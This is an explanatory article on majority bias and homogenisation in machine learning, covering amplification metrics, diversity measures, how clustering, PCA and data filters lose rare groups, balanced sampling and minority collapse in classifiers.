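# Majority bias and homogenisation in machine learning: how common concepts and values crowd out rare ones, and how this is detected and corrected

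## What do majority bias and homogenisation mean?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, in which some languages, opinions and turns of phrase occur millions of times and others only a handful of times. This imbalance can lead to majority bias, where a system gives a common group, concept or value more weight than its share of the data or population, or works better for it. Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a set of outputs, whether the outputs come from one model, several models or the people who use them. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. In this field, a minority is anything rare in the data, which can be a social minority but also a dialect, a species of bird or an unusual survey answer.

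### Coffee and tea

Suppose that 70% of people asked to suggest a drink say coffee and 30% say tea. A developer trains a language model (a program that generates text) on their answers and then asks it the same question 1,000 times.

| Outcome | What the developer finds | Majority bias | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 answers of coffee, 300 of tea | No | No |
| Amplified | 900 of coffee, 100 of tea | Yes | Partial |
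| Collapsed | 1,000 of coffee | Yes | Complete, within one model |
| Homogeneous across systems | Many different models all answer coffee | Yes | Complete, between models |
| Unequal service | Good answers for coffee drinkers, bad ones for tea drinkers | Yes | Not necessarily |

Amplification means that the output is more lopsided than its source, and it can happen without anyone being prejudiced. If 70% of people drink coffee and 30% drink tea, always guessing that a stranger drinks coffee is right 70% of the time. Guessing coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system optimised only for accuracy therefore does best by always guessing coffee, unless it has other information about the person.

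Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave an early definition with a formula. They used photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For example, their bias score for men and cooking is the number of pictures of men cooking divided by the number of pictures of men or women cooking. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, so the drinks model that goes from 70% to 90% coffee has an amplification of 0.2. In the photographs, men were 33% of the cooks in the training set and 16% of the cooks in the predictions. The average amplification over all activities was much smaller, at 0.05, and was 0.072 for activities that were already more than 70% one gender. One activity ended in collapse, with men making up 88% of the people tuning something in the training pictures and all of them in the predictions.

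*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that this measure lumps together different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is overall. For example, the 2017 formula counts an activity with 55% men as leaning male even if men are 60% of everyone in the collection. Amplification is also not inevitable. In controlled experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found it mainly where the model could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing it was supposed to classify.

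Unequal service is a different kind of problem, because counting drinks does not reveal it. Suppose a model gives sound brewing advice to 95% of coffee drinkers and 60% of tea drinkers. If 70% of users drink coffee and the rest drink tea, the model scores 84.5% overall, and a developer who looks only at the average will miss the gap. Real gaps like this can affect whole regions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites several studies in which language models did significantly better on questions about Western countries than on questions about the rest of the world.

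### One model, many models, and the choice of baseline

Collapse within a model and sameness between models are separate properties. If seven of ten models always answered coffee and the other three always answered tea, each would have collapsed, but a person who consulted all ten would still see the human split. Most work distinguishes the two properties. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a large study of open-ended questions, separates repetition within a model from homogeneity between models.

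In a real counterpart to the drinks example, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave language models short prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Name a beverage" and asked for one-word answers. In a first round with 44 models, 94% of answers to the tree question were oak, compared with 31% of first answers in a survey of American students. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all four times it was asked for a cheese, while most of the other models named cheddar. Its answer was as fixed as theirs, but it added variety to the group because it was different.

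On one census question, the models did not follow the human majority. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, but the models named it only once in 174 answers and spread their answers over Canada, Japan and France. Models can therefore converge on an answer that most people don't give. For example, a model that always answered tea would be homogenised without favouring the majority.

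All of these judgements depend on what the model's output is compared with. This may be the training data, as in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), which defines its subject as a narrowing from human-written training data to model output, or it may be a human population. The two can differ. If coffee drinkers write more on the internet, a model can reflect its data accurately and still overstate how common coffee drinking is. To judge agreement between models, researchers also need a null baseline, the similarity they would expect without any homogenisation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with the choice of baseline and with the set of models and questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers resemble each other partly because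 they respond to the same prompt, so a baseline taken from answers to unrelated prompts is too low. They still found some excess similarity against a stricter baseline.

### Measuring likeness and variety

Free text is harder to count than one-word answers, because similar answers such as "I'd go for a coffee" and "How about an espresso?" share almost no words. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, image or concept. A neural network computes these lists so that similar things lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Let coffee be (4, 3), tea (3, 4) and gravel (−3, 4), each an arrow from the origin.

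Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For coffee and tea, this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and for coffee and gravel it gives (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Researchers often measure variety by sampling many answers to a question and averaging the distance between pairs.

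Clustering sorts embeddings into groups of neighbours. In k-means, the best-known method, the user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with one centre point for each. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. If there is only one group for hot drinks, the clustering doesn't show the difference between coffee and tea.

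Once the answers are in groups, entropy summarises how evenly they spread. It builds on surprisal, the quantity −log₂ p for an answer with probability p, in units of bits. Coffee at 70% has a surprisal of 0.51 bits and tea at 30% has 1.74. Entropy is the average surprisal:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The faithful model (a 70/30 split) has an entropy of 0.88 bits, the amplified one (90/10) 0.47 and the collapsed one (always coffee) 0. Bits are hard to picture, so many researchers convert entropy into an effective number, the number of equally common kinds that would give the same variety. This is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, or e to the power of the entropy if it was calculated with natural logarithms. The effective number is 1.84 for the faithful model, 1.38 for the amplified one and 1 for the collapsed one, compared with 2 for a 50/50 split.

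Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes diversity as roughly the average rarity of a community's members. This is close to what entropy computes, except that an output counts as rare only if similar outputs are rare too. Plain entropy ignores similarity, so it treats coffee and espresso as no more alike than coffee and tea.

Embeddings capture similarity in meaning, but only approximately, because they also reflect wording. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) places them alongside word-level measures, which look at vocabulary and phrases, and logical measures, which use a model to compare the propositions that texts express. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) ran a small test of how well such measures match human judgement. Eleven people marked 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. Embedding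 distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their majority verdict, and vocabulary measures had 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43. Language models that received a description of what counts as a difference for each kind of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. Every answer came from a single model and each kind of task had only 15 pairs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but embedding distance alone is clearly an imprecise measure of meaningful difference.

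### How developers make a language model

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts it to lower the surprisal of the token that follows. Unlike accuracy, average surprisal gets worse when the model overestimates the most common continuation. If 70% of the passages continue with coffee and 30% with tea, a model that assigns those probabilities averages 0.88 bits of surprisal, while one that assigns 90% and 10% averages 1.10 bits. If the model were certain of coffee, its surprisal would be infinite the first time tea came up. In principle, then, the base model does best by reproducing the shares in its data.

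Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that next-token prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, on top of the skew in data that over-represents dominant languages and cultures. A model that had learned its data perfectly would not do this, because its probabilities would match the frequencies in the data. But real models have few examples from which to learn rare things, and the step from probabilities to text can also favour common answers. Software draws each token using a setting called temperature (T), which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1. Without any change to the model, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the drinks model's share of coffee answers from 70% to about 84%, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

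A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict suitable answers to example instructions. If nearly all the people writing those answers suggest coffee, the model will too.

Next, in preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices and score each answer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and learns directly from the comparisons. Both methods keep the model close to its starting point, the reference model. RLHF does this with a KL penalty, which grows as the two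 models' probabilities drift apart. How much a modest majority among raters grows in the model's output depends on the balance between reward and penalty.

Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and attempts that pass earn a reward. Reaching a correct answer in a new way earns no extra reward.

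### Closed and open-ended questions

How much a model's answers should vary depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by how verifiable their answers are. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so any different answer is an error. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" is also factual but has many correct answers, and a model that always names Spain leaves out the rest. When asked how many divisors 196 has, a model should always answer nine, but it can use different methods to get there. Answers to design problems and questions about history can be partly verified. Creative writing and advice are the hardest to verify, and a good set of responses to them contains different plots or points of view.

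A single request can call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, a patient asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage limits should be the same every time, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Some questions seem to have only one correct answer but have more. For example, "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two, Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards. Narrowing the range of outputs can also be the goal of training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* counts a shift towards correct, fast and memory-saving code as desirable, even though it reduces variety.

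Which drink to suggest is an open question, and so are most questions about values, such as whether duty to family should outweigh personal ambition. For these questions, it matters whether the less common view appears at all over many conversations, and whether the model can represent it accurately to someone who holds it. A single reply doesn't have to give tea 30% of the space.

### Why it matters

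The most obvious concern is fair service, since people whose language or customs are rare in the data get worse answers for the same price. Another concern is representation, where Dhingra distinguishes erasure from stereotyping. In erasure, a group vanishes from the output because the model falls back on the majority. In stereotyping, the group appears but always in the same few roles. Pluralism is a more demanding goal, under which a model should reflect several sets of values when its users hold several. Rios-Sialer adds the practical argument that atypical knowledge contributes to innovation and that a system's safety can depend on how it handles rare events, such as a strange situation on the road for a self-driving car.

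Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than random guessers. Still, the result suggests that a second model's answer is a less independent check than it seems.

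In hiring or lending, the same people may then be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes how an applicant can be locked out of a market when every firm uses the same algorithm and it happens to rank them low. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data appears to make this worse. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants by lot. Part of that difference is legitimate, since competent recruiters would also agree about a poor match. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that uniform screening can help applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those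 who get offers have more to choose from.

Standardisation has other benefits. Sourati and colleagues are mostly critical of it, but they grant that language models can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, particularly in formal or high-stakes settings. For example, someone writing to a landlord or tax office in a second language may be glad to sound like everybody else.

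## How do clustering, compression and data filtering lose small groups?

Developers cluster, compress and filter the data used to build a model, and each step can unintentionally remove small groups. Clustering and compression minimise average error, to which a small group contributes little. Filters keep text that resembles what their designers chose as good.

### Why k-means merges small groups

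K-means looks for the k clusters S₁ to Sₖ that minimise the sum of squared distances between the points x and the centre μ of their cluster:

J = Σⱼ Σ(x in Sⱼ) ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assigning points and moving centres. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm always converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

Suppose that 900 points lie evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, another 20 points lie at 13, and k is 2. Points spread evenly over a width w have a variance of w²/12, so if the clusters match the two true groups, the sum of squared distances to the cluster means is 900 × 100/12 = 7,500 for the majority and 0 for the minority. If the clusters instead split the majority at 5, each half contributes only 937.5, and including the 20 distant points in the upper half adds about 579. The total is then about 2,450, so the solution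 with the lower sum splits the majority and merges the minority into its upper half.

K-means moves away from the true groups even if it starts from them, with centres at 5 and 13. The 90 majority points between 9 and 10 are closer to 13 than to 5, so they join the minority's cluster and pull its centre down to 10.1. The border between the clusters moves from 9 to 7.3, then to 6.3, and settles at about 5.2. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes the same drift of minority centres into the majority's range.

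*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) explains this algebraically. With two clusters of sizes N₁ and N₂, minimising J is the same as maximising N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². For a fixed distance between the centres, this product is largest when the clusters are equal in size. In the example, the product is about 1.2 million for the true groups and 5.8 million for the split at 5. Distance can make up for small size, but the 20 points would have to lie at about 25 before separating them gave the lower J.

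The tendency of k-means to even out cluster sizes is known as the uniform effect. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that the sizes of k-means clusters usually had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between about 0.3 and 1.0. They also found that entropy, a common score for judging clusterings, favours algorithms that even out cluster sizes, so a clustering with this fault can still score well. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) reports that k-means scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect, in a test with three clearly visible groups of 2,000, 500 and 500 points. *Effect of cluster size distribution on clustering* (2020) reports that fuzzy c-means, which lets a point belong partly to several clusters, evens out sizes more strongly than k-means.

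K-means is more likely to find a small group when it has more clusters. In the example, merging the minority still gives a slightly lower k-means error with four centres, but with five the minority gets its own. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows this on data with three groups, where k-means missed the small groups with three clusters and found them with six, though it also split the large group into four. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, sorted the embeddings of American first names into 12 clusters, one of which consisted of evidently Israeli names. They clustered distinct names rather than people, so each name counted equally, however few Americans have it.

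Other remedies have drawbacks. According to He, giving more weight to small clusters also gives more weight to outliers. Making many small clusters and then merging neighbours works, but in most versions the computing time grows with the square of the number of points. The method proposed by He makes the points around each centre repel the other centres, and large clusters repel more strongly. It did about as well as standard methods on balanced data and significantly better on imbalanced data.

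### When software deletes small clusters

A small cluster can also disappear because the software removes clusters below a size threshold. E-means, a fast version of k-means in the FAISS software library, checks cluster sizes after every five batches of data. It removes any cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and uses the freed centre to split a large cluster. Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, tested this rule on 20 clusters of 2,000 points and three remote groups of 80. E-means removed the centres of all three remote groups in all ten runs. On a forestry data set in which rare soil types form isolated groups, E-means's error after two passes through the data was 58% higher than that of ordinary k-means. With the removal rule switched off, it was 24% lower than that of ordinary k-means.

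Weiss proposes removing a small cluster only if its centre is also close to another centre (a squared distance of at most four times the average squared error). A separate clause releases centres that have received no points for two passes. On three data sets with isolated groups, the closeness condition reduced the error by roughly 10% to 80%. On collections of embeddings it never prevented a removal, because the small clusters there were mostly redundant, in the sense that removing one adds little squared error. Tea is close to coffee in an embedding, so Weiss's rule could still delete a small tea cluster even if users cared about the difference.

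### Noise labels and minimum sizes

Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN find regions where points lie close together, and the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. These methods easily detect the gap between 10 and 13. But the user must set a minimum size, and the methods label points outside any sufficiently dense region as "noise". The 20 points at 13 form a cluster if the minimum is 15, but if it is 25, they are labelled noise along with any real errors in the data.

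Some topic models, which sort documents by subject, use the same rule. The popular BERTopic clusters document embeddings with HDBSCAN and by default requires at least ten documents per topic. Documents on rarer subjects end up in an outlier category or in a neighbouring topic. Older topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation describe every document as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, so a rare subject may not get its own. Before fitting the model, users also often delete words that occur in only a few documents.

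No clustering method avoids every problem. *Clustering* (2018) points out that single linkage, which puts any two sufficiently close points in the same cluster, is unaffected by cluster size but can group points that are very far apart.

### Two definitions of fair clustering

Researchers who study fair clustering assume that the groups are known and ask how clustering should treat them. One measure they use is balance. If a cluster has *a* members of one group and *b* of another, its balance is the smaller of *a*/*b* and *b*/*a*, and a clustering's balance is that of its least balanced cluster. In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2017) require every cluster to reach a chosen balance, so that each group has roughly its overall share in each one. Their algorithm first builds fairlets, which are small sets of points with the right mix, and then clusters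 the fairlets. This makes sense if the clusters are used to decide who receives something, such as a job advertisement.

Another answer is equal cost. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2021), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, choose the centres that minimise the average squared distance of the worst-served group g:

max over g of (1/|g|) Σ(x in g) minⱼ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

On benchmark data, their version of Lloyd's algorithm equalised the groups' clustering error with a negligible increase in running time. However, some points end up farther from their cluster centres, as in the example of the 900 and 20 points.

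| Solution | Centres | Average squared distance, majority | Average squared distance, minority | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 5.0 and 13.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 7,500 |
| K-means | 2.6 and 7.9 | 2.1 | 26.4 | 2,440 |
| Balanced, cut at 5 | 2.7 and 7.6 | 2.1 | 67.2 | 3,250 |
| Equal cost | 3.6 and 10.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4,320 |

The two definitions conflict. Requiring balance assigns ten of the minority points to a centre more than ten units away, so the minority is served worse than under ordinary k-means. Requiring equal cost brings a centre much closer to the minority but more than doubles the majority's average cost and raises the total by 77%. Neither gives the minority its own cluster. Both methods also require a group label for every point, which a developer using clustering to discover hidden groups doesn't have.

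### Compression and fair PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. For data centred on zero, the first direction is the unit vector w that maximises the variance (1/n) Σ (w · x)². This is the same as minimising the average squared distance between each point and its compressed version, known as the reconstruction error. Each further direction maximises the variance while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

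In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 900 drink coffee and differ only in how strong they like it, with a variance of 4, and 100 drink tea and differ only in how long they steep it, with a variance of 9. Across the whole group, strength has a variance of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and steeping time has a variance of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If PCA can keep only one direction, it keeps strength. It then reconstructs every coffee drinker perfectly and treats all tea drinkers as identical, with an average squared error of 9. The result also depends on the variance within each group. If the variance among tea drinkers were 40, PCA would keep steeping time and treat all coffee drinkers as identical.

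*The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) found that, on real data, PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces less accurately than photographs of men's, and data about less educated people less accurately than data about more educated people. The gap between women and men remained when the researchers sampled both equally often, so adding more women to the data would not have been enough to close it.

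Their fair PCA defines a group's loss as its average error under the shared compression minus the error it would have if PCA were fitted to that group alone, and minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. It subtracts each group's own best error because some groups are harder to compress than others, and requiring equal errors could make the easier group worse off without helping anyone. In the drinks example, each group alone would have no error, so fair PCA picks a slanted direction that leaves both with an error of 2.8. The average error over all 1,000 people rises from 0.9 to 2.8. Keeping both directions would remove the error. With two groups, the 2018 paper's algorithm may need one more direction than the user asked for, which explains the paper's subtitle, *One Extra Dimension*. Later work by some of the same researchers removed this extra dimension for two groups, but the method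 still needs group labels.

### What quality filters remove

Developers select the training text for language models from huge crawls of the web, and they can discard most of what was crawled. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open dataset, keeps 2.1% of the original text. Many pipelines use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles.

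In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out whose writing ten such filters remove. A filter modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when set to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, and kept 38% of news correspondents' pages when set to keep only the top 10%. All the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Topic explained more of the filtering than geography did, but filters for English also caused regional gaps. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed another English test. Foreign names caused it to misread the English on some of these pages, and others included a translation. Filter scores had no significant relationship with a country's GDP, and the filters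 favoured individuals over organisations.

Newer classifiers aim to recognise educational value, but style still affects their scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the content. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have changed some content. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that changing the sample of texts used as good examples also changes which areas of knowledge get through the filter.

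### Dialects and minority topics

The best-documented case is African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in 12 open collections, and in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages. One collection, C4, has versions with and without a banned-word filter. By their counts, the filter removes 37% of the documents in African American Language but only about 8% of all documents. Of the 16 newer filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in this dialect than text in mainstream White English. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, so favouring text that resembles Wikipedia doesn't always disadvantage the dialect.

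Their counts depend on a classifier that learned the dialect from tweets and made many mistakes. Three annotators who were native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the C4 texts they checked, and least often where the classifier was most confident. Keeping more of this text would not automatically represent the community better. In the version of C4 filtered with the word list, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

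Filters against harmful content can also make vulnerable groups rarer in the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found this in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe, although the filters did reduce harmful content. A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words from C4 flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. A list of slurs, however, flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how much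 text about each group is removed overall. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

*SLAyiNG* (2025) found that a small model predicted queer slang less well when it came from sentences with low quality-filter scores, but found no significant link with toxicity-filter scores. Toxicity filters may therefore not be the main reason models handle slang poorly. The link with quality scores is only a correlation, and unusual sentences may be both hard to predict and likely to score badly.

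Deduplication can help or harm minorities. Removing exact copies mostly affects common material, such as a news story that hundreds of sites have reprinted, and so increases the share of everything else. Semantic deduplication, as *Spokes* (2026) describes it, clusters embeddings and removes near-duplicates. If the embedding model was trained on little text in a dialect, it may place quite different texts in that dialect close together, and deduplication would then discard real variety.

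### Is strict filtering worth the loss?

Developers filter strictly because it often produces better models. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models did better after several passes over a small, high-quality selection than after one pass over a larger, less filtered one. This held for every model size and amount of training tested. But a model can improve on average while getting worse at a regional dialect.

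Other results suggest that looser filters would do little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining surprisingly resilient to text that filters usually reject. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data at scale, and that tiny "golden" selections are too uniform to train on. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), on speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, recommends separating difficult but valid examples, such as rare words or speakers who switch between languages, from examples with wrong transcripts. The valid examples should stay in the data, with suitable weight, and native speakers should help decide doubtful cases.

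### Balanced sampling

Besides removing bad data, developers can reduce the share of common material. A simple method, described in *PolyGen* (2026), counts how often each concept occurs. It keeps every mention of a concept that occurs at most t times and keeps each mention of a more common concept with probability t/count. With t = 30, a concept with 20 mentions keeps them all, while one with 3,000 keeps about 30. Together with deduplication, this reduced 100 million image captions to 13.1 million.

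If the data have no captions or labels, clusters can stand in for concepts. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) applies k-means first to the data and then repeatedly to the resulting centres, which counteracts the uniform effect. A single round puts many centres in crowded regions, but clustering those centres merges neighbouring ones, so common content occupies fewer clusters at higher levels. The developer then samples evenly from the top of the hierarchy downwards.

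Small clusters can run out of items, so an even draw needs a cap. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sounds, takes at most n recordings from each cluster and chooses n so that the total comes as close as possible to the target size N:

minimise |N − Σⱼ min(n, sⱼ)|, where sⱼ is the size of cluster j

For clusters of 900, 90 and 10 items and a target of 200, n is 100. The sample contains 100, 90 and 10 items, so the smallest cluster's share rises from 1% to 5%. *Scalable Data Balancing for Unlabeled Satellite Imagery* (2021) reports 90% accuracy after balancing in an early test, compared with 40% for a baseline.

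Balancing works only if the clusters separate the minority from the majority. In the example of 900 and 20 points, drawing 100 points from each of the two k-means clusters would yield about four or five minority points out of 200, the same 2.2% share as before. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) describes this problem in image collections, where standard k-means places most centres near common classes and only a few near rare ones. The result also depends on the embeddings. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (2025) found balancing tissue images by cluster effective, but the method relied on the embeddings of a single existing model.

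Complete balance may not be the right target either, since it can give a few odd or faulty items as much weight as an entire common subject. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) therefore samples common concepts less often and rare ones more often, without making them equally frequent. Developers can also choose the proportions by their effect on benchmark scores. In *Organize the Web* (2025), changing the mix of topics and formats raised a model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. Adding the same step to the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2. However, the mix was tailored to two of the nine tests, so it favours subjects that improve scores on those two, which are not necessarily the rare ones.

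## What happens to rare concepts inside a neural network?

Even when rare examples stay in the training data, a network may represent them less distinctly than common ones. In a classifier, several rare classes can end up with the same internal vector. In a search system, more numerous neighbours can displace rare documents from the results even when the rare documents have good embeddings. Researchers also ask whether language models process every language, and perhaps every culture, through English.

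### How a classifier merges rare classes

The lower layers of an image classifier turn each picture into a feature vector h, which is an embedding of the picture. The last layer holds one vector wₖ for each class k and scores the class by the dot product wₖ · h. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(wₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Training lowers cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the correct labels. If every class has the same number of examples and training continues long enough, the features of each class gather around one point and the class vectors spread as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so the vectors for three classes are 120° apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse, although the classes remain distinct.

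Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens when the classes are unequal. Whole networks are too complicated to solve mathematically, so they kept only the last layer and let the optimisation choose every feature vector freely, within a limit on length:

minimise (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ L(W hₖᵢ, yₖ)

subject to (1/K) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² ≤ E_W and (1/K) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ‖hₖᵢ‖² ≤ E_H

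L is the cross-entropy, W the matrix of class vectors, yₖ the correct label, N the total number of examples and nₖ the number in class k. The limits E_W and E_H stand in for weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that penalises large weights.

In the main case Fang and colleagues analyse, every common class has n_A examples and every rare class has n_B, which gives an imbalance ratio R = n_A/n_B. As R rises, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together. Above a threshold R₀ they are identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The rare classes then get equal scores, and so equal probabilities, whatever the input. Suppose the vectors for three rare species in a bird classifier have collapsed. If the classifier gives those species a combined probability of 90%, each gets 30%, however clear the photograph is.

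This happens because separating the rare classes lowers the average loss very little. With R = 1,000, the three rare species supply only 0.04% of the photographs, so the limited vector length lowers the loss more when the common classes use it. Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically. Their proof that the vectors merge covers only the limit as R goes to infinity.

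They then trained two kinds of image network, VGG and ResNet, on ten categories of clothing and ten categories of small photographs. In both kinds, the cosine between rare-class vectors reached 1 once the imbalance was large enough. Sometimes the imbalance had to be extreme. A ResNet trained with seven common classes collapsed at R = 3,000 on the clothing, which left two pictures per rare class, and at R = 5,000 on the photographs, which left one.

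A further test separated the effects of imbalance and scarcity by keeping each rare class at five or six pictures while the common classes grew. Accuracy on the rare classes fell when the common classes were 1,000 times as large. One ResNet recognised only 5.5% of rare clothing items, less than the 10% expected from random guessing, because it misclassified many of them as common ones. Identical class vectors can't fully explain this. A classifier trained mostly on common classes also learns to predict them more often, as in the earlier example of always guessing coffee.

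### When does minority collapse occur?

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out an exact threshold for a closely related model, which penalises long vectors instead of capping their length. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the rare classes collapse when

N λ ≥ √n_B

With k_A common classes and k_B rare ones, the same condition in terms of the imbalance ratio is

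R ≥ (1/k_A) × (1/(λ√n_B) − k_B)

For five common classes, five rare classes with 100 examples each and λ = 0.005, the threshold is (20 − 5)/5 = 3, so rare classes can collapse when common ones are only three times as large. Cutting the regularisation to a tenth raises the threshold to 39.

Hong and Ling tested the formula by training a ResNet on photographs, and the rare classes collapsed where the formula predicted, including at the ratio of 3. The formula for complete collapse, in which the common classes merge too, was less accurate. For three common and seven rare classes, it predicted complete collapse at a penalty of 0.0102, but the network collapsed between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

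More data can make collapse more likely. If a developer collects four times as many examples of every class but leaves λ unchanged, the left side of the first condition quadruples while the right side only doubles. If the developer instead lowers λ in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, the left side stays constant and collapse becomes less likely. Hong and Ling prove that the class vectors then slowly approach the evenly spaced arrangement as the dataset grows, even though R stays the same.

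Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived a threshold for each class separately. Their model allows only features that are zero or positive, as in many real networks. A class collapses if its number of examples is at most

N² λ² K/(K − 1)

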